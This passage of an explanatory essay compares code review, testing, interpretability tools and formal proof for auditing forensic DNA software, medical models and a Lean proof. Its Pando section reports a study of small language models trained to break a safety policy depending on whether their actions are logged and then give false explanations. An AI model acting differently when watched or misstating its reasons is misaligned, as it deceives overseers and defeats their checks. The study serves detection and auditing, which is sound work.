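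Defence lawyers accept part of the developers' argument. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025), a court filing about STRmix, argues that neither a defendant's review of the code nor tests on samples with known contributors guarantee that software is free of flaws. It asks for independent checks of the program against detailed written requirements. The lawyers had reason to set a high standard, because they wanted to cast doubt on the evidence against their client.

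The FST case supports using both code review and testing. The review uncovered a routine that the laboratory knew about but had not disclosed, which is the kind of thing reading code is best at finding. But the review showed only that the routine could remove evidence helpful to a suspect. It took hundreds of tests to find out how often this changed a result.

### Reading the weights

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for looking at a neural network's weights reveal more than the model's answers do. They trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules, each a decision tree that used one to four of ten named facts. In one scenario, the models decided whether to break a safety policy, and the rule could depend on whether anyone was logging their actions.

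Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one. A model in the last group might act on the logging but blame the user's lack of authorisation. An AI agent then saw ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes together with one extra source of information, and had to predict the model's answers to new inputs. Its average accuracy was:

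| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own account | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Here, gradients measure how much the answer would change if each fact changed slightly. Relevance patching, a related method, scores how much each fact matters. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into features that people can try to name.

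When the model was truthful, asking it was the best method. When it was silent or lied, relevance patching helped most, improving on the ten examples alone by about four or five points. Sparse autoencoders and most of the other tools added nothing reliable. Zhong and colleagues found that some of these tools mainly picked up which fact the model was reading, such as the colour of a car, so an auditor could not tell from them whether that fact affected the decision.

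Looking inside was most useful when there were few test results. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points, and its lead shrank as examples were added. One method that never looked inside did nearly as well with ten examples. It searched for decision trees that fitted the examples and took a vote among them, which gave 77.1% for silent models and 78.5% for lying ones. Its advantage was that the rule was known in advance to be a tree. A developer who restricts a model's form in advance gives every later tester the same advantage.

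When the rules used four facts, the best tool reached only about 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A real audit would usually be harder, because these models were small, their rules were of a known type and their inputs were clearly labelled. It would be easier in one respect, because an auditor can choose revealing questions, whereas the agent was given ten random ones.

### Why a computer could check 17 million lines

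In November 2026 a computer checked every step of a mathematical proof about a hundred times as long as TrueAllele's code. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and someone reading ten lines an hour would need about 850 working years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

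Because the claim was exact, a computer could check the proof, and nobody had to follow all of it. People only had to confirm that the final statement, which is short, was the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program was sound. How the AI found the proof didn't affect the check, so even a completely opaque system could have produced it.

Most deployed models have no such statement to check. A proof that a sepsis model works would first have to define sepsis. Epic itself told Becker's Hospital Review that there is no single, universally accepted definition, and the 2021 dispute was largely about how to define it. Developers train models to detect pneumonia because nobody can write down exactly which X-rays show it. The New Jersey defenders argued similarly that nobody can verify ordinary software without detailed requirements.

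Some narrower claims are exact enough to prove. For example, a lender could require that higher debt never improve an applicant's score. If the model is a short rule or an additive model, a computer could confirm this for every possible applicant. The proof would cover only that stated requirement, so the model might still be inaccurate or have learned from faulty records.

The right method therefore depends on where the fault is and on whether anyone can say exactly what correct behaviour would be:

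| Fault | Example | What finds it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on what doctors already suspect | Epic's first sepsis model | A test that counts only scores from before doctors act, or a specialist reading the list of inputs | A test that counts all scores |
| The model recognises where the data came from | Pneumonia X-rays | A test at an outside hospital, then a look at the images | New images from the same hospitals, or the code |
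| A misleading pattern exists in every hospital | Asthma and pneumonia | A readable model and a doctor who knows how hospitals treat patients | Tests on past records from anywhere |
| Test data leaks into training | Civil-war predictions | Reading the code and rerunning a corrected version | Rerunning the original code |
| The program departs from its description | FST | Reading the code, then testing with and without the change | Overall error rates |
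| A coding slip gives odd results | Errors known to STRmix's developers | Testing, use and recalculation, then reading part of the code | Code review alone |
| The model misdescribes its own rule | Pando | Many test questions, helped by gradient-based tools | Asking the model |
| One step in an argument is wrong | A proof in Lean | A computer check against an exact statement | A human reader faced with millions of lines |
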